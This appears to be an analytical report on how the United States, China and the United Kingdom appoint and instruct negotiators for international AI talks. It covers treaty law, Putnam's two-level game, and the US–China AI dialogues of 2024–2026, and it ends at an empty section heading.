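# How Countries Choose Negotiators and Set Mandates for International AI Talks

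## What a delegation and a negotiating mandate are

Before a government negotiates with other countries about artificial intelligence, it decides whom to send, what those people may agree to and what they must refuse. These choices differ between governments, and the same government's choices can change within a couple of years. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, diplomats and White House security staff led the talks. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department headed the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry co-chaired for China, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese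 vice-premier He Lifeng instead led talks in New York that covered AI, trade and investment together, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) describes He Lifeng as China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States.

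### Delegations and full powers

A delegation is a group of people, under a named head, that a government accredits to speak for it in a negotiation. The other members usually come from ministries and agencies with a stake in the subject. For the Geneva talks, the White House listed American officials from its own staff, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from at least six bodies, including the science ministry, the internet regulator and a foreign affairs office of the Communist Party. Officials from that many offices rarely all want the same thing, so governments normally settle a common position before anyone travels. The US government calls this the interagency process.

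To commit a country to a treaty, a delegate generally needs full powers, a document in which a competent authority of the state names who may negotiate the treaty, adopt its text or express the state's consent to it. Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a person represents a state if they produce full powers, or if practice or other circumstances show that the states meant to do without the document. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it, because their office allows them to perform every act in the making of a treaty. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, and a delegate accredited to a conference can do the same for a text adopted there, but these posts alone do not let them give the state's final consent.

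Treasury secretaries and vice-premiers are not on that list. Bessent and He could agree to open a dialogue, but to sign a binding AI treaty, each would need full powers unless both sides understood that these were not required. If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it.

### Mandates, instructions and red lines

Full powers are a state's formal proof to other countries of who may act for it, and they include little about what that person may concede. A negotiating mandate is the authority a government gives its delegation, covering what it may negotiate, what it should seek and what it may not concede. Instructions are the orders, usually confidential, that a capital sends its delegation before and during the talks. A mandate might allow a delegation to discuss safety tests for AI models, and on the third evening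 the capital might instruct it to accept a shorter list of tests in return for something else. A red line is a term the delegation must refuse even if the refusal ends the talks.

Because governments keep most of this secret, outsiders often have to guess, and they can easily infer too much. After the September 2026 talks, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, The Business Times reported. His remark doesn't establish that Bessent's mandate excluded export controls or that they were a red line, because it would also be true if China had not raised the subject or if both sides had postponed it. A published mandate is much better evidence than a negotiator's recollection, which is usually better than an inference from how the talks went.

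Secret limits also give a state little legal protection. Suppose a delegate has full powers to commit her state to a treaty but secret orders never to accept a clause covering private companies, and she accepts one. Under Article 47 of the United Nations convention, her state cannot use those orders to undo its consent unless it told the other negotiating states about them beforehand. Similarly, Article 46 lets a state undo its consent because of a breach of its own rules on who may conclude treaties only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A cautious government therefore leaves final consent to a later step at home.

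### Treaties and declarations

That later step is ratification, the formal act by which a state binds itself to a treaty. The United Nations convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Delegates first adopt a text. By default, all the states that drew it up must consent, but at an international conference two-thirds of those present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Representatives then sign the treaty. Signing can bind a state immediately if the treaty says so. If the treaty calls for ratification, signing only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join.

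A state that dislikes one clause can also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies the clause's legal effect for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose. A government can therefore sometimes join a treaty that contains a clause it cannot accept. A delegation may care as much about keeping the right to make reservations as about the wording.

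Domestic law determines who must approve ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. A political declaration sets out shared aims but isn't binding under international law. In most systems, a president, prime minister or minister can approve one without a vote in the legislature.

The latest US–China understandings look much more like declarations than treaties. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the agreement exists only as an understanding between the two leaders, it falls outside the convention's definition of a treaty, which requires written form, and the Senate has nothing to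 vote on. The same is probably true of the dialogue on "superintelligence" that Bessent had described nine days earlier. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents among the plans for that dialogue. Because a president can make such commitments alone, the next president can drop them without anyone else's approval.

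### Putnam's two-level game

Negotiators have to worry about more than formal votes at home. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game that leaders play on two boards at once. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each of them takes it home, where constituents accept or reject it as it stands. If they amend it, the negotiators have to start again. In practice the levels overlap, because negotiators consult at home before they travel and try to judge during the talks what will pass.

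Putnam calls the home stage ratification, a term he uses much more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any formal or informal decision at home that an agreement needs. Legislators, ministries, interest groups or the general public may make that decision. In one of his examples, a debtor country agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, but its labour unions then refuse to cooperate, so ratification fails without a vote. Even a declaration on AI needs ratifying in this sense, because a government can sign a pledge to test AI models and then discover that the companies that own the models will not hand them over.

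A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would pass at home. A deal is possible only where every party's win-set overlaps, which is more likely when the win-sets are large. Small win-sets also raise the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, where a negotiator promises something in good faith and then cannot deliver it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. Partners who remember this may trust the next American promise less, even if the negotiator is sincere.

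Domestic politics can also help countries reach agreement. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that foreign pressure helped it to prevail. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end, so his public statements did not reveal a real German red line. Putnam concludes from such cases that where opinion at home is divided, binding instructions issued in advance can rule out deals that both countries would have ratified.

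The historian David Milne (2011) used new archival research to challenge the theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*. An especially doubtful simplification is Putnam's initial assumption that the chief negotiator has no policy preferences and wants only a deal that constituents will like. He rightly relaxes this later, because a leader who dislikes a treaty can refuse it even when the country would have accepted it.

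### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100 measures how far an AI treaty binds companies. At 0 it places no duties on them, and at 100 it binds every company fully. Country A wants strict rules, and its institutions and interest groups would accept anything from 40 upwards. Country B wants loose rules and would accept anything up to 70. Both would accept a treaty between 40 and 70. For simplicity, assume they settle at the midpoint, 55.

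Now suppose that B's legislature raises the majority a treaty needs, so that nothing above 50 can pass. The overlap shrinks to the range from 40 to 50, with a midpoint of 45. B has moved the likely deal ten points its way without offering A anything. But if the legislature raises the required majority again, so that nothing above 30 can pass, no deal is possible, because A still needs at least 40.

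| | A accepts | B accepts | Both accept | Likely deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40–100 | 0–70 | 40–70 | 55 |
| B narrows its win-set | 40–100 | 0–50 | 40–50 | 45 |
| B narrows it again | 40–100 | 0–30 | nothing | none |

The example follows one of Putnam's diagrams, in which one side first requires a larger majority and then unanimity. The economist Thomas Schelling had already written in 1960 that "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". Political scientists call this Schelling's conjecture. It implies that a country whose negotiators visibly cannot concede much because of constraints at home gets better terms if there is a deal, but runs a greater risk of getting no deal. Researchers have since tested the conjecture statistically on climate and trade negotiations.

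Suppose B was originally indifferent between a treaty at 70 and no treaty, and values a deal by how far it falls below 70. A deal at 55 is then worth 15 to B, and a deal at 45 is worth 25. If the first deal was certain, narrowing the win-set is worth the risk only if the chance of the second is above 15/25, or 60 percent. A country that misjudges the other side's limit can easily end up with a lower chance than that. Putnam reports that negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other capitals.

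The word "manifest" matters in Schelling's sentence because a limit has no effect on the other side unless they know about it and believe it. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators, a number anyone could check. Vaguer complaints are less persuasive because every negotiator has a reason to make them. A British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called lamenting one's constraints at home "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Foreign partners can also demand that a negotiator secure some flexibility at home before the talks open.

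### What counts as a hardline position

Here, a hardline position is one that a state holds on a given issue even at the risk of no agreement, whether it demands stricter rules or weaker ones. People often use the word loosely for governments they dislike, but testing what causes hardline positions requires a definition that two observers could apply to the same record with the same result.

The definition of "hardline" applies to a country's position on a particular issue, not to the country as a whole. A government may refuse to compromise on whether a treaty covers private companies but be flexible about who chairs the meetings. A country can also be hardline at either end of the scale. In the invented example, B becomes hardline when it will accept nothing above 30. If A announced that it would accept nothing below 80, A would be the hardline country, although many people would call its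 position ambitious.

Hard tactics, such as threats, extreme opening demands and public scolding, are separate from the terms a state will accept. A state can use all of them and still sign, or refuse the one clause that matters after two years of courteous talks. After the Geneva meeting in 2024, American officials complained of China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese side complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). These statements are evidence of tone, but not of which agreement either government would have turned down.

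Better evidence of a hardline position would be a published mandate that forbids a concession, a refusal to sign because of a named clause, or a demand that a state maintained after others warned it would prevent agreement. The failure of talks is not enough. Calling a position hardline because the talks collapsed, and then using that position to explain the collapse, is circular reasoning.

### Five possible predictors

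There are five competing explanations for why a state takes a hardline position: its industry's interests, the number of its veto players, its type of regime, the party in power and its lead ministry. These explanations overlap, and some predict how firm a country will be but not on which issues.

Industry interests predict which way a country will push in negotiations. Putnam expects the groups that a deal affects most to have special influence over ratification, particularly when the burden falls on only a few of them. Constituents also compare a deal with no deal rather than with their ideal treaty, so those who lose little if talks fail are the hardest to satisfy. By this reasoning, a country that is home to large AI developers would press for weaker duties on companies, while a country whose firms mostly buy AI from abroad would have less reason to. A government that pushed for strict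 duties against the wishes of its own large developers would be evidence against this explanation.

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. More veto players should mean a smaller win-set and so a firmer position, in whichever direction they lean. But the size of the win-set also depends on how opinion divides and on the voting rule. Putnam gives an example with two possible treaties. In a divided country, 45 percent of constituents would accept only the first treaty, 45 percent only the second, and 10 percent either one rather than have no treaty. Under simple majority rule, each treaty could pass with 55 percent. In a more united country, where 90 percent would accept only the first treaty and 10 percent would accept either, only the first could pass. Under a two-thirds rule, however, the divided country could ratify neither.

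Democracies are usually expected to be more tightly constrained than other regimes. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot claim as credibly that politics at home prevents a concession, which should leave them with a larger win-set and a weaker bargaining position. He also cautions against overstating this, because ratification in his sense need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. A one-party state may also have veto players, though they are harder for foreigners to identify.

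A change in the party in power can explain why a country reverses its position within a few years more easily than its constitution or regime type can, because those mostly stay the same for decades. Putnam makes this criticism of theories that rely on the "strength" of a state. If a country's position flips after an election while its institutions and industry are much as before, the new government is the most obvious possible cause.

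The lead ministry may matter because ministries care about different things. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department felt most strongly about sea-lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. Putnam warns that if each office sets the national position on its own issue, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. A finance ministry that handles both trade and AI can concede on one to gain on the other, but security officials with a mandate for AI alone cannot. Rank also matters. Senior negotiators usually have more favours to hand out at home and can deliver more, while a junior official can more plausibly say that the decision isn't theirs to make.

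The change between Geneva and New York is not enough to show which of these explanations is right. Between 2024 and 2026, the White House passed from one party to the other, and the Treasury took over the American lead from diplomats and security staff. Any change in the American position could have come from the new president, the new ministry or both. Separating their effects requires a case where only one of them changed, such as a new government that left the same ministry in charge.

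## How the United States, China and the United Kingdom appoint and instruct negotiators

Formal procedure is the easiest constraint on a delegation to check, because governments publish much of the law on who may negotiate and who must approve the result. Suppose the United States, China and the United Kingdom are negotiating a treaty that would require each government to make its AI developers report serious safety incidents. Each government must choose a head of delegation, draft a position, clear it with other offices, approve changes during the talks and accept the result. The three governments divide these jobs very differently, and their procedures for accepting the result differ so much that this should affect what their negotiators want from the start.

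### The United States: permission to negotiate

An American president can choose almost anyone to lead a delegation, so a Treasury secretary can lead talks on AI. The rules on what the delegation may do are much tighter, and most of them are in Circular 175, a State Department procedure from 1955. Under the version in the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), officials may not negotiate a treaty or other significant agreement, or hold exploratory discussions on one, without written authorisation from the Secretary of State or an officer the Secretary has empowered to give it.

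Officials request this permission in an action memorandum, accompanied by a legal memorandum and, if one exists, an American draft of the agreement. The department's lawyers, its congressional liaison office and other interested bureaus must clear the request, as must any outside agency with a substantial interest, such as Defense or Commerce. The incident-reporting treaty would probably face a further check, because the State Department will not authorise a commitment likely to require a significant new domestic regulation without confirmation that officials have consulted the White House budget office. American negotiators therefore have to consider the domestic cost of a duty on companies before they agree to it.

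This process also applies to other agencies that want to negotiate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an agency must consult the Secretary of State before it concludes an international agreement, and it may not start negotiating until the consultation is complete. The State Department aims to finish most consultations within 30 days. The Commerce Department, which sent officials to the Geneva talks in 2024, has a standing order that gives its general counsel a role in the process.

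Clearance through the National Security Council is a separate step, and Circular 175 does not list the council among its clearing offices. Congress created the council in 1947 to advise the president and coordinate the departments concerned with security. Officials from the interested agencies try to agree on a position in one of its lower committees. If they can't, the dispute goes up to their deputy secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. Each president can reorganise these committees. Their papers are usually classified, so outsiders can rarely tell which agency prevailed. One person can also control both State Department and council clearance, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio could after Trump made him acting national security adviser in May 2025.

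Once talks begin, negotiators may not present anything as the American position if it goes beyond their authorisation or instructions. To depart from an authorised position, they need approval from the Legal Adviser's office and the interested assistant secretaries or their deputies. If another country offered to accept incident reporting in return for an American promise to share safety test results, the delegation could send the offer to Washington but could not accept it on the spot. Permission to negotiate doesn't include permission to sign, which officials must specifically request in writing.

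These rules bind officials, but they give foreign governments little basis for challenging an agreement. Under the federal regulations, an agreement stays valid in American and international law even if officials skipped the required consultation. A president who settles a point personally with a foreign leader does not need the Secretary of State's permission. The regulations are looser for non-binding texts, on which agencies should consult the State Department "as appropriate".

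### Treaty, executive agreement or non-binding text

A treaty is the hardest way for the United States to enter a binding international agreement because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by making a binding executive agreement based on an earlier treaty, legislation or the president's own constitutional authority. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), Congress can authorise such an agreement in advance, approve it after the executive has signed it, or let the executive negotiate and sign but require a later vote before the agreement takes effect. Passing legislation is easier than getting a treaty approved, though perhaps not by much, because it requires a majority in both chambers and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

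Circular 175 lists eight factors for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, including how far the agreement commits the nation as a whole, whether it is meant to affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation, and which form Congress prefers. The incident-reporting treaty would heavily commit the nation as a whole and might also affect state laws and need new legislation, so it would be difficult to conclude without Congress. An alert channel between two governments would be much easier for a president to agree to alone, because it places few duties on anyone outside government. The State Department's lawyers consider doubtful cases and may consult Congress, and the Secretary decides any that remain unresolved.

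It is uncertain how far presidents can bind the country on their own authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited statutes more than any other basis for its recent executive agreements, but it relied only on the president's constitutional powers for several of them, including a security agreement with Ukraine. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements when they settled financial claims against foreign countries, but courts have said little about the limits of the power. A president could try to conclude a binding AI agreement this way, but relying on the same authority to impose a reporting duty on private companies would be much riskier.

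A non-binding text needs no vote. It differs from a binding agreement mainly in that the parties do not intend to be legally bound. Federal regulations also normally require a binding agreement to be specific enough to judge whether a party has complied. They give a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of wording that is too vague. A pledge to strengthen cooperation on AI safety would probably also be too vague, but a duty to report defined incidents within 72 hours could be binding if the parties meant it to be. Negotiators who want to avoid a Senate vote can therefore draft a non-binding text from the start.

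The United States has already joined a non-binding text on AI, the multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department told Congress that the text rested solely on the president's constitutional authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service found the same justification in every legal statement that the department had published for such texts up to July 2026. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the United States praised non-binding texts for their flexibility and "minimal procedural or other requirements".

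### Reporting to Congress

Congress passed the Case–Zablocki Act in 1972 because members worried that presidents were bypassing the Senate and making commitments without telling Congress. The original act required the Secretary of State to send Congress binding executive agreements within 60 days of their entry into force, but it did not cover non-binding texts. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the act "long-outdated" in a report printed in the Congressional Record (2022), and Congress amended it that year.

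Since September 2023, the Secretary of State has had to send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly report of new agreements, with their texts and the legal authority for each. The report includes agreements signed but not yet in force, which gives Congress time to legislate against them. It also includes non-binding texts, but only if they could significantly affect foreign policy or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about them in writing. The opposition can therefore force disclosure, as it did in April 2025, when the senior Democrat on the Senate committee asked for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people deported from the United States. The Secretary included it in the next month's report.

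Several exceptions matter for AI. The act exempts non-binding texts that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The regulations also make it unlikely that the State Department will send Congress published summaries of meetings between senior officials, or non-binding texts from the United Nations or the G20 that become public within 30 days.

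The reported understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping humans involved in military decisions might fall into one of these gaps. If the two leaders meant to make a binding oral agreement, American officials would have to write it down and report it. If they meant it to be non-binding, the act does not explicitly require officials to write it down, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials could also treat it as the summary of a meeting, or rely on the Defense Department's authority. But a military subject does not by itself exempt a text, since the State Department reported the multilateral understanding on military AI.

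Even when reporting works as Congress intended, it does not give Congress a veto. The duty to report non-binding texts begins only after the parties have finalised them, so members may not see a commitment until after the president has made it.

### China: the State Council and the Party

Chinese law also assigns each step to a named office, although Communist Party bodies that work in secret may make the most important decisions. The basic statute is the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, 1990). When China negotiates in the name of the country or its government, the Foreign Ministry drafts the Chinese text, or another ministry drafts it in consultation with the Foreign Ministry. The State Council, the central government under the premier, then normally decides whether to approve it. A ministry can make an agreement in its own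 name within its field, but it must go to the State Council if the matter is of major importance or touches another ministry's powers. An agreement on incident reporting would affect at least the science ministry and the internet regulator, so it would almost certainly need the State Council's approval.

The State Council also appoints the negotiator, after the Foreign Ministry or another ministry submits a request. The premier or the foreign minister signs the full powers. As under the United Nations convention, the premier and the foreign minister do not need full powers themselves. A vice-premier such as He Lifeng does, although he ranks above the ministers in the State Council.

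On paper, changing position during talks looks harder in China than in the United States. If negotiations make a major change to a draft that the State Council has approved, the ministry must resubmit it for approval. In Washington, assistant secretaries and lawyers can approve a departure from the authorised position. The Chinese statute doesn't define a major change, so a delegation may have more room than the rule suggests, though stricter confidential instructions could leave it with less.

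After signing, China sends some treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises many of the legislature's powers between its annual sessions. These treaties include political treaties such as peace treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and treaties whose parties have agreed to require ratification. If the Standing Committee approves, China's president ratifies the treaty. Other agreements may need only the State Council's approval, and some need no approval after signing. An agreement that created a reporting duty might therefore not need the Standing Committee's approval if the duty matched existing Chinese law, but would need it if the duty contradicted a statute.

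The State Council added detailed rules in 2022, which took effect on 1 January 2023. The rules have 36 articles and set time limits for steps such as opening negotiations and presenting full powers, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022). Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) reports that lawyers in the ministries concerned must review a treaty before anyone signs it, and should consult the Justice Ministry if a clause conflicts with Chinese law.

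The 2022 rules require officials to report to the Party's Central Committee before concluding a treaty that involves vital national interests in fields such as the economy or security. A treaty on advanced AI would very probably qualify. More broadly, Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国对外关系法* (2023), the Law on Foreign Relations, places all of China's foreign affairs work under the Party's centralised leadership.

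Within the Party, the main coordinating body is the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. It had been a leading group since 1981 until Xi Jinping made it a formal commission in March 2018, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The commission's office had a representative in the Chinese delegation at Geneva. From July 2023, Wang Yi was both director of that office and foreign minister, which shows how closely the Party and government channels can overlap. Military AI may also involve the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is not part of the State Council. Article 13 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, makes it responsible for international military exchanges and cooperation.

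None of these texts shows who decides China's red lines on AI. Outsiders can't normally see what ministries report to the Central Committee, whether the commission changes a draft, or what instructions a delegation receives. The origin of the 2022 rules is also unclear. Chang (2024), a research fellow at a strategic studies society in Taiwan, points out in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements* that the government published draft regulations for comment in 2017, but the public heard no more about them until the State Council issued different rules five years later. Chang does find some transparency after China has signed a treaty, because the law requires the Foreign Ministry to compile China's treaties and register them with the United Nations.

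The Standing Committee's formal power also does not show how much independent influence it has. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and had still not ratified it more than 25 years later, so a Chinese signature does not guarantee ratification. The most likely explanation is that the Party leadership did not want to ratify the covenant. There is little public evidence that the leadership wanted to ratify it and legislators stopped them.

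### The United Kingdom: ministers and Parliament

British ministers negotiate treaties under the royal prerogative, powers once held by the monarch personally that ministers can now use without an Act of Parliament. No statute specifies who must lead a delegation or what instructions it should receive. The prime minister or the minister responsible for the subject can choose the head of the delegation, and that minister's department usually drafts the position with help from Foreign Office lawyers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology usually leads on AI, but this varies with the treaty. For example, the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, signed the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, for the United Kingdom in September 2024.

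If a position affects several departments, British ministers normally clear it through a Cabinet committee, often by exchanging letters. This is a convention of Cabinet government, so the prime minister can settle a dispute quickly or take over the subject. Ministers can also change a delegation's instructions during talks without asking Parliament.

Parliament's formal role begins after signature, under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Before the government ratifies most treaties, a minister must lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, with an explanatory memorandum. If neither House passes a resolution against ratification in that time, the government may ratify the treaty. Parliament does not have to vote in favour, the government does not have to provide time for a debate, and members cannot amend the treaty.

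The House of Commons has more power to object than the unelected House of Lords. If the Commons votes against ratification, a minister can state why the government still wants to ratify, which starts another period of 21 sitting days. The Commons can then vote against it again, and in principle could keep doing so indefinitely. The Lords can only force the minister to explain. In January 2024, the Lords voted that the government should not ratify an asylum treaty with Rwanda until its safeguards were in place, and the government ratified it in April. The 2010 Act allows ministers to skip the waiting period in exceptional cases, unless either House has already voted against the treaty.

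The rule that ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law may matter more for AI. Because of it, ratifying a treaty does not by itself create duties for British companies. The government would need a new Act to require incident reports unless existing legislation gave ministers that power, and it normally puts such legislation in place before ratifying. An Act requires only simple majorities, and the Lords can usually delay a bill but not stop it permanently. A government with a secure Commons majority can therefore accept duties that an American president could not confidently promise. A minority government, or one whose own members disagreed about AI regulation, would have to be more careful.

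The 2010 Act does not apply to non-binding texts, so ministers can endorse a summit declaration or a memorandum of understanding without laying it before Parliament. They may still choose to publish it or make a statement.

### What the procedures predict

If these procedures affect bargaining, negotiators are likely to avoid terms that will be hard to get approved at home, for example by proposing a non-binding text or refusing duties that need new law. The European Union sometimes publishes its negotiating mandates under the procedure in Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but none of the three countries routinely does. The table therefore compares formal powers, and its predictions assume that other influences are equal.

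| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the head | President, or an agency with the president's support | State Council, at a ministry's request | Prime minister or responsible minister |
| Who drafts the position | Lead agency or State Department office | Foreign Ministry, or another ministry that consults it | Lead department |
| Who clears it | State Department, interested agencies and National Security Council | State Council, and the Party's Central Committee for vital interests | Other ministers, usually in a Cabinet committee |
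| Who can change it during talks | Legal Adviser's office and assistant secretaries, or the president | State Council, for major changes | Ministers |
| Who approves a binding result | Two-thirds of senators present, Congress by legislation, or the president alone in some cases | Standing Committee for listed types, otherwise usually the State Council or a ministry | Government, unless the Commons objects |
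| Who approves a non-binding text | President or authorised officials | Not set out in the treaty law | Ministers |
| Prediction | Strong preference for non-binding texts, and resistance to duties that need new law | Little need to avoid ratification, but slow changes of position during talks | Readiness to accept binding duties when the government has a secure majority |

The American prediction is the clearest, but a preference for non-binding texts is weak evidence for it. A president who opposed regulation or wanted a quick result would prefer them too. Stronger evidence would be American negotiators accepting binding duties that existing law already allowed but refusing similar duties that needed a vote in Congress. If they refused both, the difficulty of ratification would explain little. It would explain even less if they rejected a non-binding declaration, because the president could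 approve one without Congress.

Ratification procedures would not explain well why China insisted on non-binding texts, since its leadership could probably get a treaty ratified if it wanted one. If a British government with a large majority refused a binding duty, that would also need another explanation, such as pressure from industry or a wish to stay close to the United States.

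## The US–China talks of 2024 and 2026

China's delegations offer a somewhat better test than the American ones of whether the lead ministry affects what a government negotiates about. The American delegations answered to different presidents, whereas Xi Jinping was in charge throughout as the Chinese lead passed from the Foreign Ministry to the vice-premier who handles trade with the United States. If the lead ministry has this effect, China's agenda should have changed too.

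### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, the American leads were Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

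The six bodies in Yang Tao's delegation were the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning.

The Americans wanted to compare how the two countries manage AI safety, complain about misuse of AI, including by China, and keep a line of communication open. China's aims are less certain. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, argues that the Chinese side mainly wanted relief from export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. China's complaint after the meeting about American "restrictions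 and pressure" fits this account, although a country can complain about a policy without making its removal a condition of a deal.

Observers also disagree about who attended. Singer writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) instead describes the channel as staffed by generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council, and finds technical expertise "sorely lacking".

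The White House named the two American leads and the agencies, but not the other delegates, so its statement doesn't settle the question. Chhabra and Center both specialised in technology policy. They knew more about AI than most diplomats, but not necessarily how to test a model. The Commerce Department had people who tested models, in what was then called the US AI Safety Institute, but the White House didn't say whether any of them went. On the Chinese side, four of the six bodies deal with science, industry, planning or the internet. Singer could still be right about the delegates if those bodies sent staff from their international offices. Both accounts would be accurate if the Americans knew more about the technology than their counterparts did, but not enough for serious work on testing.

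The Asia Society also blames the staffing for the channel's collapse after the change of president in January 2025. This is hard to establish, because new administrations often drop their predecessors' dialogues regardless of who ran them. Technical staff can also be removed for political reasons. The AI Safety Institute survived the transition under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for the AI company Anthropic.

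The most concrete result of the Biden period came from the presidents themselves, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### How AI joined the trade talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed during the summit to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The Asia Society noted in June that China had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States had issued no matching statement. For some weeks, outsiders therefore had to rely on China's account of what the two presidents had agreed.

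Trump had already put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of trade negotiations with China, and the Asia Society says the AI dialogue grew out of those negotiations. This suggests that Trump chose a team already talking to China rather than looking for the department that knew most about AI. The Treasury had rarely been important in American AI policy, and the Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want to take part. Bessent did have his own reasons to care about AI, and Singer reports that before the summit he had warned that attackers could use it against American banks on a large scale.

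Former American officials told Chow that another reason to talk was to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government with that aim would benefit from meetings even without an agreement, and its delegation would need very little authority to make concessions.

The trade negotiators first discussed AI in New York on Sunday, 20 September. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The article, from the state news agency Xinhua, names nobody else on the Chinese side and covers AI in one sentence at the end, after several on trade.

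Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry gave a little more detail, reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). A spokesman called the session the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism", the regular series of trade talks then in its eighth round. The round also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The ministry expected follow-up work to stay within that mechanism. China therefore treated the dialogue as a new one under trade officials rather than a second meeting of the Geneva group.

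Xi then travelled to Washington for a summit with Trump. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which cites the Chinese foreign ministry, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House gave a similar account but called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It said the leaders had agreed to use that wording, but the Chinese ministry still wrote "AI". Because the two governments published different names for the subject of their agreement, their accounts of more substantial points also need comparing.

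### Shenzhen, November 2026

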